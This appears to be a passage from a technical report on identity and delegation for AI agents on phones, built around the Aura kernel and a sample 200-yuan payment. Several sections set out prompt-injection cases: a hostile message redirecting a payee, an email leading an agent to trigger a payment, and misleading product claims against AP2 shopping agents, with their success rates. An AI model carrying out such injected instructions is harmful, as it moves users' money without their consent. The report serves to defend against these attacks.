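| W3C verifiable credential | Version 2.0 is a Recommendation; DID 1.1 is a candidate | This issuer made this statement | A trusted issuer, and agreed fields for agents |
| BlockA2A | Its research group has moved on to InterSAGE | The agent's key signed this, with a shared record to check against | Access to the ledger, and honest entries |
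| Android key attestation | Built into Android; details vary by phone | Where the key is and the state of the device | Vetting of the developer, and a capability limit |

A designer starting now would probably do best to combine them. The phone could use key attestation when it applies, the registry could issue its answer as a standard verifiable credential, and agents could present that credential over A2A. The designer wouldn't need to invent a new format, but someone would still have to define the permissions in S_max so that "submit a payment" meant the same thing to every phone maker.

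### Who should run the registry

Zou and colleagues suggest that phone makers and operating-system companies run the registry with other interested parties, either as one service or as a federation. Phone makers are the obvious candidates because they already control the secure boot chain that has to contain the root keys. But some have their own assistants, such as Honor's YOYO, and could delay or refuse registration of a competitor's. After the dispute over the Doubao phone, Tencent seems unlikely to let ByteDance's hardware partners decide which agents are registered.

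A federation would spread the power among several registries whose credentials every phone accepts. It would also give attackers more targets. Suppose that each of n registries has a probability p of wrongly issuing a serious credential in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 20 registries and a 1% risk for each, the combined risk is about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the risk does grow with the number of registries if any member can vouch for any developer. The federation could reduce the risk by allowing each member to vouch only for developers assigned to it, or by requiring two members to sign credentials for payment agents.

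*AONA* (2026) proposes something in between, with a common root of trust but decentralised verification. That would suit companies that accept the same basic rules but do not want any one of them to handle every application.

A public body would have less commercial reason to favour one assistant over another, and the law could require it to explain its decisions and hear appeals. But it might be slow, and a government could use it to suppress software it disliked. No public body has authority everywhere, so a Global Agent Registry would probably become several registries that partly recognise each other. China, where phone makers already do without Google's services, would very likely have its own.

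The most workable arrangement may be for phone makers to issue credentials under published rules and for a regulator to hear appeals from developers they turn down. Phone makers would keep the technical work, but a small competitor could challenge a refusal.

### Wrongful issuance and revocation

A registry can issue a credential to the wrong party if an applicant deceives it, an employee is corrupt, or an intruder steals a key. This happened on the web in 2011, when an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those of its honest customers.

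Aura's design would make such a response difficult. The root keys are in the phone's secure boot chain, so replacing one would probably take a system update, which many older phones no longer receive. InterSAGE also has the registry sign each credential with its root key, so that key would be in use every time someone installed an agent. Certificate authorities on the web normally keep the root key offline and use it only to approve lesser keys for daily work. A phone registry could do the same, and phone makers could install a spare root key from the start.

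*Federating Trust Perimeters* criticises current identity systems for keeping no tamper-evident record of who belongs to a federation. A public log that nobody can edit undetected would also help expose wrongly issued credentials. Phones would accept only credentials in the log, and Example Pay could watch it for credentials it had not requested. A false credential could still be issued, but it would be hard to use for long without detection. Log entries would need to omit the user's account, because otherwise they would reveal which apps each person uses.

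It also has to be clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes a recommendation that every identity issued to software have a named owner on record. For a phone agent, the bank could then contact that owner before asking the registry to revoke a credential that thousands of customers were using.

In Aura, an app that exceeds its declared limits or bypasses the kernel can have its credential revoked. The revocation has no effect until the phone receives it. If phones fetch a new revocation list every six hours, a revoked agent can keep working for up to six hours. If an attacker blocks the list, the agent works until its credential expires, or indefinitely if the credential formula doesn't include an expiry date.

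The kernel could refuse to work with an old list, but then a user with no signal couldn't set an alarm. Setting the list's maximum age according to the risk makes more sense. A payment agent might need a list less than an hour old, while the alarm clock could use last week's.

### Small developers

Developers who now make their own signing certificates would also need a vetted account, security hardware for their key and a review of the permissions they request. A bank could easily meet these requirements, but a student who has written an agent for her grandmother's phone might give up.

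The registry could remove some of the burden by running a shared service that keeps developers' keys in its own hardware, although this would break Aura's rule that the key never leaves the developer's infrastructure. It could also match its review of developers to the risk, with an automatic check for an agent that only sets alarms and a full review for one that moves money. InterSAGE takes a similar approach to agents. It allows three levels of protection for an agent's key, from an ordinary protected file to a TEE, and lets an app set a minimum level of identity assurance for the agents it deals with.

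Users should probably also be able to approve an unregistered agent for use on their own phone, as long as other apps can see that nobody has vetted it. The student's agent could then still help her grandmother, though the bank could refuse it. Scammers could talk people into approving malware this way, so unregistered agents should start with very few permissions.

### Tracking users through their agents

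Aura's identifier includes the user's account. If an assistant presents the same credential to WeChat, Taobao and a bank, the three companies can match their records of that user even if the user has a different account with each. Some designs treat a persistent identifier as an advantage. *TessIndex* argues that commerce between agents needs stable identities, and *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes tool providers logging an agent's identifier at every call to enforce quotas and bill for usage.

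A plain hash of the developer, the app and the user's phone number would do little to hide the account, because anyone could compute the hash for every phone number in a country and look for a match. *TessIndex* avoids this by giving each agent a random identifier, but if the identifier never changes, others can still use it to link a person's activities.

The public key and the registry's signature can also link an agent's activity across apps, since both stay the same each time the agent presents the credential. Some newer formats let the holder reveal only selected fields, such as the developer's name. That hides the account but does not stop tracking if the key and signature are still reused. To prevent tracking, the phone would need a separate identifier, key and credential for each app. The registry would have more work, though the phone could request credentials in batches.

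The registry could also track people. In Aura's procedure, it receives an identifier that includes the user's account whenever someone installs an agent, so it could list which agents each person has. It need not learn when people use those agents because, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out, a verifier can check a verifiable credential offline. But if the verifier checks each credential's revocation status with the registry, the registry can see when the credential is used. The verifier can prevent this by downloading the whole revocation list.

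The simplest remedy is to leave the user out of the registry's credential. The registry would certify the developer, the build and the key, and the phone would keep its own record of which user the agent was working for. Aura's kernel already links the system agent to the active user's account each time it starts, so there is little need for the registry to identify that user.

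## Proving identity and authority during a task

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to pay John 200 yuan with Example Pay, the fictional payment app from the sample credential. The phone must verify that the programs involved are genuine, and Example Pay needs evidence that the user wants to pay John this amount. Aura checks the programs thoroughly, but a verified agent can still pay the wrong person.

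### The payment in Aura

Aura splits the work between two kinds of agent. The system agent comes with the phone, interprets the user's request and plans the steps, but it cannot operate other companies' apps. An app agent carries out one app's part, in this case Example Pay's. Every message between them goes through the Agent Kernel. Zou and colleagues describe a series of checks that would go roughly like this for John's payment:

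1. **The system agent presents its credential.** This happens when the system agent starts. The kernel checks the registry's signature and links the agent to the account of the phone's active user.
2. **The kernel checks the app agent's credential.** When the system agent calls on Example Pay, the kernel verifies that app agent's credential and loads its capability limit, S_max, as a rule to enforce.
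3. **Both agents receive session tokens.** A session token is a short-lived proof, issued after a credential check, that its holder has been verified. The system agent gets one at startup and the app agent gets one when the system agent calls it. Each has to present its token with every sensitive request.
4. **The kernel matches each call to a process.** It looks up the caller's process number and user ID in the operating system's own records and compares them with its record of who holds which token. It rejects a token that comes from any other process. If Example Pay crashes, its token stops working and it has to authenticate again.
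5. **The kernel tests the request against the capability limit.** The system agent's model works out which permissions this step needs, P_req. Here they might be "look up a payee" and "submit a payment". The kernel requires P_req ⊆ S_max, meaning that every permission requested must also be in the limit. If the limit includes a permission that the app does not currently hold, the kernel asks the user.
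6. **The app agent signs its reply.** The reply might give the payment's status and a reference number. The kernel checks the signature before the system agent's model reads the reply.
7. **The kernel logs the action.** The log holds the user's request, the plan, the reply and any sensitive calls, along with the credential of the agent responsible for each.

Zou and colleagues call this mutual attestation. Each agent proves its identity to the kernel and relies on the kernel to have checked the other, so the agents don't examine each other's credentials. This saves developers from writing the checks, but a flaw in the kernel would affect every agent on the phone. Before moving any money, Example Pay's server could ask for the TEE's attestation that the kernel is genuine.

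Aura also pauses payments and certain other sensitive operations, and applies the rule about tainted data. Before a payment leaves the phone, a language model compares it with the user's request and the task history, and either lets it through or asks the user to confirm.

In Aura's optional faster mode, the kernel waits for this comparison only the first time an agent performs a given type of operation in a session. After that, it lets similar operations go ahead and checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, it stops using this mode for the agent and alerts the user. An alert about a second payment could arrive after the money has gone, so a phone maker should probably turn this mode off for transfers.

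The log stays on the phone in an encrypted database, and the user can delete entries. If there is a dispute, the kernel can export a TEE-signed digest of the log. But a user who wanted to deny making a payment could delete the record first, so Example Pay would be wise to keep its own signed copy of the request.

### Why identity is not authority

Now suppose a hostile message has led the system agent to use an attacker's account number instead of John's. The system agent and Example Pay are still genuine, and their tokens are still in the right processes. P_req doesn't change either, because a permission to submit a payment includes neither a payee nor an amount. So a transfer of 20,000 yuan to the attacker passes the subset test, as would a transfer of 200 yuan to John.

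*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent may use from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. The paper audits the public code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools are available, but by default none reliably blocks a call whose values are unauthorised. Stripe's toolkit, for example, forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies, though Stripe's servers may do further checks.

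The subset test in Aura also restricts only the tools. Aura does check the values when it pauses before a payment, but that check depends partly on a language model's judgement. A language model also produces P_req. Mellafe Zuvic warns that letting a model set its own limits is circular, since hostile text that corrupts the request can corrupt the limit too. S_max avoids this because the registry signed it in advance, but it has to cover everything the app will ever do. John's payment needs a narrow limit that the model cannot influence.

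ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own control, shows what such a limit could look like. It is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the payment tool. It allows a payment only if:

- the tool is on a list
- the payee belongs to an approved set
- the amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling
- the request comes with a key that prevents duplicates.

Anything else fails, including a request that causes an error. In one demonstration, LangChain carried out an attacker's change to a payout account, but ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls made over 40 rounds by a model that was given its reasons for refusing. An earlier version accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. These are small tests by the program's own author, but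 they suggest that checking values is practical.

In ScopeGate, whoever runs the system approves the payees. That suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but a phone user may want to pay someone new, so the user has to approve the payee at the time.

### A delegation for one payment

Delegation is a user's grant of authority to an agent for stated actions. For John's payment, it should contain at least the following. The values are illustrative.

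| Field | Sample value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | Example Pay account ending 4471 | Taking money from another account |
| Agent | Digest of the system agent's public key, beginning 7c1e | Use by another program |
| App | com.example.pay and its certificate digest | Use with a counterfeit or a different payment app |
| Payee | John's account, ending 0926 | Sending the money to someone else |
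| Amount | Exactly 200.00 yuan | Changing the amount |
| Expiry | 15:05, five minutes after approval | Use long after the user has forgotten about it |
| One-time number | 839204716 | Paying twice |

In the notation used for Aura's credential, this is

D = Sign_user(user ∥ agent ∥ app ∥ payee ∥ amount ∥ t_exp ∥ n),

where t_exp is the expiry time and n is the one-time number. The user approves these details on a protected display, and a key in the TEE signs them. The agent then signs the payment request with its own key, so someone who copies D cannot use it without that key too.

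Example Pay's server would check both signatures and confirm that the agent's key is the one named in D. It would also compare the request's account, app, payee and amount with those in D, and check that t_exp has not passed and that n is unused. Ordinary code can do all of this without a model that an attacker could manipulate.

The payment request has to specify the payee's account, not just a name, because the user may know two people called John and an attacker can open an account under that name. Something still has to connect "John" with an account number before the user approves the payment. It would help if the confirmation screen showed whether the user had paid that account before.

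The server should mark n as used in the same operation that makes the payment, or two copies of the request arriving together might both succeed. The number also lets the agent safely resend the request if the connection drops after the server has paid John but before it replies. The server recognises n and returns the original result without paying again.

The system agent may need to pass its authority to another agent, which should receive no more than it needs. If A_0 is what the user granted and each later agent gets A_1, A_2 and so on, then

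A_0 ⊇ A_1 ⊇ A_2 ⊇ … ⊇ A_k.

South and colleagues describe two ways to narrow a token's authority. Each agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which makes the tokens easier to revoke but adds delay. Or the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone, which some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, allow. These tokens are harder to revoke once an agent has passed them on, so South and colleagues suggest limiting how many times an agent can use them, which would be once for John's payment.

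In April 2026, *AI Identity* reviewed existing standards and found that they handled authentication best, covered simple delegation partly, and did not address chains of several agents like this one.

### Delegation standards in late 2026

**OAuth** is a widely used system that lets a person give one service limited access to another service without sharing a password. The person approves a list of permissions, and the service receives a token. South and colleagues argue that agents should stop impersonating users and that a token should name both the user and the agent. A bank's records would then show who granted the authority and which agent used it.

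Several proposals extend OAuth to AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) combines OAuth with OpenID Connect, which adds user sign-in. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) defines standard fields for an agent's identity, attestation and delegation chain. These fields would help Example Pay identify the agent, but a general permission to make payments would still be too broad for John's 200 yuan payment.

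Two existing OpenID specifications could provide part of what is missing. FAPI, a security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, ties each token to its holder's key, so a copied token is useless without that key. CIBA lets an agent request the user's approval through a prompt on a trusted device. *AI Identity* objects that CIBA can't keep up with agents that act constantly. The objection is fair for an agent making hundreds of decisions an hour, but it matters much less for an occasional payment to a friend.

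Web Bot Auth, the draft standard mentioned earlier, covers **signed web requests**. Its specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), became an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group draft in September 2026, replacing Meunier and Major's individual draft from August. The provider publishes its keys at a fixed web address, so a website can recognise the same agent on later visits even if the provider changes the key.

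A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the user authorised the request, and the draft leaves delegation out of its scope. The signature can also cover as little as the website's name and the address where the provider publishes its keys. Someone who obtained such a request could change the requested page or the request's contents and reuse the signature until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To protect a payment, the agent would also have to sign the request's full address and a digest of its contents, and the server would have to reject repeated requests.

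**Signed payment mandates**, part of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google introduced in 2025, come closest to the delegation for John. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate covers paying for it. When the user is present, they approve the exact purchase on a trusted surface, which must run ordinary code, not a language model. When the user is away, the agent works within limits they approved in advance. That approval names the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

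In AP2, an open mandate sets limits in advance. After presenting one, an agent may not present another until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. Otherwise, it could use the same approval for several purchases. A compromised agent might ignore this rule, so the companies checking mandates should keep their own record of what the agent has already used.

AP2 is hard to use for John's payment mainly because it expects a merchant to sign the checkout, and John is not a merchant. The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. According to *AP2*, a reference page from the software vendor Lumar, the protocol was donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, in April 2026 and was in "early pilots" in late July. Two FIDO working groups are developing standards from it, according to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu.

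| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it can prove | Can it reach a native phone app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with the agent named in the token | OAuth is established; the agent extensions are proposals | The user gave this agent certain permissions | Only through an interface that the app's company provides |
| Signed web requests | IETF working-group draft | A holder of the published key signed this request | No, though an agent could use them with the company's web service |
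| AP2 mandates | Version 0.2, in early pilots | The user approved a purchase or limits on it | Only if the merchant and payment companies support AP2 |

None of these methods can attach proof to a tap. As South and colleagues point out, an agent that operates the screen bypasses the controls companies build into their programming interfaces. When the agent taps, the app contacts its server using the user's existing login.

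### The confused deputy

The classic example of a confused deputy involves a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells it, the compiler was allowed to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in the same directory. The compiler was genuine and nobody had stolen its authority, but it overwrote the billing records because it had the right to change that file, even though the user did not.

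*Proof-of-Continuity* gives a general definition. Let U be the party making a request, D the deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o. D is a confused deputy if

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

and D exercises that right because of U's request. Priv means the set of rights that a party holds. In the payment example, U is whoever wrote the hostile message, D is the agent, and the right is to spend money from the user's account.

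*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, as an authenticated user getting an agent to do something the user is not allowed to do. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent could prevent this by checking the employee's permissions. The same check would not protect John's payment, because the user is entitled to spend their own money. The agent also has to establish whose wish it is carrying out.

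Proving authority becomes harder when several agents are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify who is calling but cannot tell that an email prompted the call.

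Mellafe Zuvic cites tests of 27 models that measured how often they attempted an unauthorised action when an attacker presented it as necessary for the user's task. Cheaper models suited to heavy use did so 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. The tests ran in a sandbox and counted attempts, not losses. Still, a phone maker that chose a cheap, fast model would need more checks outside the model.

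Signed mandates do not solve this either. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that AP2's signatures do not cover the product listings, tool results and messages that shape a mandate before anyone signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) distinguishes between protecting the execution of a payment and protecting the reasoning that led to it.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how much this matters. They put misleading text in product descriptions and tried three attacks on AP2 shopping agents using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models:

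- The agent fetched another user's payment details in 90% of trials.
- It put together a validly signed cart that did not match what the user had seen in 56%.
- It chose a more expensive product after reading a single claim about stock or a product's lineage in 73.3%.

The claim about the product contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would not help. The attack succeeded on all 17 Google models in the study, but only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies. That result suggests that training can make a model resistant, but a buyer could not have predicted a model's resistance from its maker or price.

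Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present included no constraints, and that the accompanying software accepted an empty list of constraints. A company checking delegations should therefore reject one with a missing payee or amount rather than assume that anything is allowed.

Their defence ties each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each item in the cart to the listing that the user saw. It blocked the first two attacks without any false alarms. It could not detect the misleading claim because the resulting cart matched the listing, so it prompts the user to confirm spending they have not authorised. The prompt is unnecessary if the user states a budget in advance.

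John's payment should be easier to protect than shopping because the user has already specified the payee and the amount. Once the user has signed D, the agent no longer needs a general right to make payments. It can make only a single payment of 200 yuan to one account, which leaves an attacker very little authority to misuse through a hostile message.

The process is vulnerable before the signature. A message claiming that John has changed banks is also a factual claim, and it could put the wrong account into D. The user should check a new account with John another way, such as by phone. A vaguer request, such as "pay John what I owe him", is riskier because the agent also has to find the amount, perhaps in a message that someone else wrote.

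### Attacks and checks

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy separately from token theft and from agents with too much authority, which is useful because a check that stops one of these may not stop another. The table covers Aura's checks and the payment delegation described above, which Aura does not include.

| Attack | What stops it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit app | Checking the app's certificate or its agent's credential | A familiar icon, package name or on-screen fingerprint |
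| Malware posing as the agent | A key in the TEE, and matching each token to its process | A list of approved package names, or analysis of tapping patterns |
| Stolen token | Matching the token to its process; cancelling it when the process ends | A long random token that any process can use |
| Replayed request | A one-time number that the server marks as used | A valid signature, or an expiry time that has not passed |
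| Code inside the genuine process | Nothing in Aura's identity checks; a narrow delegation limits the damage | Matching the token to its process |
| Hostile screen text | A delegation with the payee and amount fixed, if the user approved the right ones | Credentials, session tokens and signed replies |
| Compromised phone | A server that checks a delegation approved on a protected display | A key in the TEE, if the attacker can still request signatures |

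Aura cancels old session tokens when an agent restarts, so no one can replay them. But Zou and colleagues do not describe a one-time number for each payment. A genuine agent that sent the same request twice in one session would pass the token check both times.

Many apps include libraries from other companies, for advertising or analytics for example, and these usually run in the app's process under the app's user ID. If one of Example Pay's libraries were malicious, the kernel could not distinguish its calls from the app's own. Example Pay could put its payment code in a separate process, but the kernel would also have to give that process its own key, because Aura identifies an app by its user ID and package signature. If each payment required its own delegation, the library could at most submit a payment that the user had already approved.

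On a compromised phone, the attacker may control the operating system that supplies the process numbers and user IDs. They could then make a malicious program look like Example Pay and have the TEE sign its requests without copying the key. Aura's startup checks would detect altered system software, but not necessarily a takeover after the phone boots. Android's Protected Confirmation is designed to remain trustworthy even if an attacker controls the kernel. A server that required this confirmation and checked the payee and amount itself could rely less on the rest of the phone.

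### Apps that offer only a screen

Aura replaces screen reading with structured messages, so it depends on each developer to build an app agent. If Example Pay's developer has not built one, the system agent cannot make the payment.

A phone maker could add screen control as a fallback and keep some of Aura's protections. The kernel could still authenticate the phone agent, check the target app's certificate, restrict which apps the agent may control and log its taps. It could also treat all text from the screen as tainted.

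But the kernel would detect a tap at certain coordinates, not a request to pay John 200 yuan. Example Pay would then send the payment request to its own server, normally in an encrypted message to an approved domain. The kernel could detect that connection, but not who would receive the money. It would also have no signed reply to check afterwards.

For a payment, the safest fallback is probably for the agent to fill in the form and leave the last step to the user. The user should check the account and amount on Example Pay's own page, then enter a PIN or use a fingerprint.

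The operating system could make the fallback safer by reporting more of what it knows. For each display that the agent uses, the agent would need to know:

- which app owns each window, and that app's signing certificate
- the order of the windows, including transparent ones
- which window would receive a touch at a given point
- whether any of this has changed since the last screenshot.

The agent could send these details back with its tap, and the operating system could cancel the tap if they were out of date.

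For each touch, the target app would need the operating system to report whether it came from the physical screen or from software, and if from software, which verified agent sent it and by what route. Identifying the agent would be difficult over the debugging connection, where several programs share one account. The operating system would have to make each program authenticate separately or label the touch as coming from unidentified software. Example Pay's server would also need a version of the report signed in the TEE, since malware could alter an unsigned report that came through the app.

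A label on the touch would identify the agent but would not show that the user had agreed to the payment. The operating system could pass the signed delegation to Example Pay along with the final tap, and Example Pay could compare the delegation with the form. The developer would need to add this comparison to the app and its server, but that should be less work than building a complete app agent.

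Like blocking accessibility services, these labels could shut out people who depend on those services. A reasonable compromise might be to report the source only for sensitive actions, such as payments, and to require apps to offer another way to confirm them.

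## Testing whether an identity design works

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao Mobile Assistant and found that Aura was safer and faster. Aura's credentials can account for very little of this improvement, because the test had no category for counterfeit apps or impersonated agents.

### What Aura's test measured

The tasks came from *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 250 tasks for agents on emulated Android phones. Of these, 100 are low-risk, 100 are high-risk and 50 contain prompt injections. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a photo over Bluetooth. The photo is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk version. Comparing the two helps to separate caution from incompetence, since an agent that shares neither photo may just be bad at using Bluetooth. Agents built on Microsoft's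 Phi-4 model, for example, refused many of the high-risk everyday tasks but completed the fewest low-risk ones.

Zou and colleagues selected 80 tasks, 35 low-risk and 45 high-risk. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the times cover only the low-risk tasks.

| System | Low-risk tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Standard | 26 of 35 (58% to 86%) | 19 of 45 (29% to 57%) | 441 seconds |
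| Doubao-Pro | 27 of 35 (61% to 88%) | 18 of 45 (27% to 55%) | 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (81% to 98%) | 2 of 45 (1% to 15%) | 69 seconds |

The introduction to the Aura paper puts Doubao's rate on harmful tasks at over 50%, but its abstract and results give about 40%.

The intervals here are Wilson intervals, which work better than simpler methods when a test is small or a rate is close to zero. If p̂ is the observed rate in n tasks, the interval is

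(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Aura's harmful tasks, p̂ is 2/45, or 4.4%, but a true rate of 14% would also be compatible with the result. Even so, Aura's interval is well below both of Doubao's, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The intervals for low-risk tasks overlap, which makes that improvement less certain.

These intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample of independent cases. Zou and colleagues call the tasks representative but don't explain how they chose them. They also don't explain how they scored Doubao, although MobileSafetyBench's automatic scoring relies on information from an emulator.

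Aura's speed advantage is easier to explain, because its structured messages avoid the need to interpret a new screenshot at every step. Doubao got stuck on a list of Bluetooth devices that kept refreshing. On a phone without a SIM card, it reported sending a text message even though the screen showed a failure. A structured reply with a clear status should prevent both problems.

Aura's two low-risk failures came from its language models. In one, the system agent repeated the same call until the 800-second time limit. In the other, the model that checks actions against the user's request misclassified a harmless action as dangerous and blocked it.

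### Why the test does not measure identity

Ten of the 45 high-risk tasks involved prompt injection. The other 35 covered ethical compliance, offensive content, private information, and bias and fairness. In many tasks of this kind, the user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse. An identity check would not help, because the user, the agent and the app are all genuine.

Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten injection tasks, so Aura could not improve on that result. The harmful tasks they did carry out were all in the other group. Zou and colleagues don't give Aura's results by category, but if either of its two failures involved an injection, Aura did worse than Doubao on those tasks.

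The paper's own explanations also attribute some of Aura's successes to defences that don't depend on credentials. In one case, the user asked the agent to forward a memo containing a passcode, but the memo said not to include the passcode in the message. The model that checks actions detected the contradiction and blocked the message. In another, the user asked the agent to comment on a post containing hate speech, and the social media app's own agent refused.

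Aura and Doubao also differed in several ways besides the identity layer. Aura ran on a simulated device with mock interfaces in place of real apps, and it used Google's Gemini-3-Flash model. Doubao is a commercial product that had to work through real screens. Nobody can tell how much the identity layer contributed without a run of Aura in which only that layer was turned off.

Later work from the same group does not fill this gap. *InterSAGE* (Zou and colleagues) leaves performance measurements and attack tests to future papers. The later *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of computer, but describes performance and security testing under realistic conditions as still pending. It compares its design with six other systems on 15 features, but the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, using public documentation and code. There seems to be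 no published evaluation of Aura by anyone outside the group, and no published test of a comparable identity system for phone agents under attack.

### A test of the identity layer

A useful test would try the attacks that an identity layer is supposed to stop:

| Attack | What the tester does | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit app | Installs an imitation of the target app, signed with a different key | The agent opens it or sends it the user's data |
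| Malware claiming to be the agent | Presents the agent's name or a copy of its credential from another process | The kernel or the target app accepts it |
| Replayed request | Sends a completed payment request again | The server pays twice |
| Altered request | Changes the payee or amount after the user's approval | The server makes the changed payment |
| Revoked credential | Uses a credential after the registry has revoked it | An app accepts it after the deadline for updating the revocation list |

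Aura would probably fail some of the replay attempts as it stands, since Zou and colleagues describe no one-time number for each payment.

The tester also needs exact rules for deciding what counts as a success. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines impersonation as an agent presenting a proof that passes the identity check for an identity belonging to someone else. The same paper gives a definition of authorisation that includes revocation. Agent A may do p for user u at time t only if

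(u, A) ∈ Own ∧ (u, A, p, t_start, t_end) ∈ Del ∧ t_start ≤ t ≤ t_end ∧ ¬Revoked(u, A, p, t).

Own lists which agents belong to which user, and Del lists the users' delegations. The agent must belong to the user and have a delegation for p that is in force and unrevoked. For a payment test, p must specify the payee and the amount, as in the delegation for John's payment.

The tester would run every attempt twice, with the identity layer on and off. With the layer off, the kernel would still pass messages between the agents but would accept any certificate, credential or signature. The model, the apps and Aura's other defences would stay the same. If b attacks succeed only with the layer off and c succeed only with it on, the layer's effect over n pairs is

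(b − c) ÷ n.

The tester should confirm that each attack works with the identity layer off before crediting the layer with stopping it, because an attack may fail for other reasons. Two of the attacks on Wu and colleagues' patched agent, for example, relied on launch methods that the agent never used.

It would also help to include attacks that the layer shouldn't be able to stop, such as a hostile message inside the real WeChat. InterSAGE (Zou et al.) puts this problem outside the protocol's scope when the agent misuses permissions it really has. These attacks should succeed about as often with the layer on as with it off, so a large drop would suggest that something else had changed between the runs.

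Honest tasks matter just as much, because a system that refuses everything would stop every attack. They should include events that could confuse an identity check, such as:

- an app update, or a developer's legitimate change of signing key
- a second phone on the same account
- a restart in the middle of a task
- a lost connection, after which the agent has to resend a request.

For each honest task, the tester should record whether the system completed it, asked the user or refused. MobileSafetyBench counts asking for consent as a refusal. This makes sense for harmful tasks, where asking gives the user a chance to prevent the harm, but on honest tasks it would hide the difference between one extra question and a payment that never goes through. Zou and colleagues do not report how often Aura asked for confirmation.

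### How many attempts are enough

The formula used for Doubao's ten injection tasks can also show how large this test should be. If an attack's true success rate is q, setting (1 − q)^n to 5% gives an upper bound on q, with 95% confidence, after n independent attempts without a success:

q_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 attempts without a success, the bound is 0.99%. For 45 attempts without a success, it would be about 6.4%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. A single success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

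Each of the five attacks needs its own 300 attempts, because testing 1,500 counterfeit apps would provide no evidence about replayed requests. Adding 300 honest tasks and running everything twice would bring the test to 3,600 runs. On one device, this would take about three days at Aura's average speed and more than 18 days at Doubao-Standard's. That seems feasible for a phone maker, although resetting the phone between runs would add time.

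Independence is harder to achieve. Comparing two certificates gives the same answer every time, so installing the same fake WeChat 300 times is not much better than installing it once. The tester needs different apps, phones, software versions and starting conditions. If the attempts come in groups of m similar ones, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number is roughly

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

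If attempts on the same app had a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts on each of 30 apps would provide only as much information as about 55 independent attempts. The upper bound would be about 5% instead of 1%.

The honest tasks need a similar calculation. If 300 of them produced no false refusals, the true rate could still be close to 1%. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day might then see a false refusal about every ten days. Users may tolerate that when transferring money but find it annoying when setting an alarm.

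### Attackers who adapt

As with Doubao's injection tasks, the 1% bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. If an app skipped the certificate check after a particular kind of update, 300 attempts without that update would not reveal the problem, and an attacker who knew about it could succeed on every phone that had installed the update.

The file-deletion test in *Mind the Gap* shows how misleading a fixed attack can be. The first 60 trials produced one confirmation, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 9% for the confirmation rate. That interval applies only to the attack used in those trials. After the attacking app supplied a reason for the deletion, the rate rose to 57%.

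An attacker can also try more than once. Even if the true success rate were 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate per attempt is therefore much less reassuring if the system allows unlimited retries.

After the fixed test, skilled attackers who are independent of the designers should get the design documents and a set amount of time to break the system. They should be free to bypass the identity layer as well as attack it directly, because testing with forged credentials alone would miss some weaknesses. For example, *AgentKernel* (Zou et al.) acknowledges that its security argument fails if an agent keeps old login details or has direct access to files that the kernel does not control.

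The results should include the success rate, how long the attackers took to find a working attack, and what access they needed. The designers could then fix the problem and invite different attackers to try again. If the second group only repeated the first group's attacks, the designers would learn whether the fix stopped those attacks, but not whether the system was secure.

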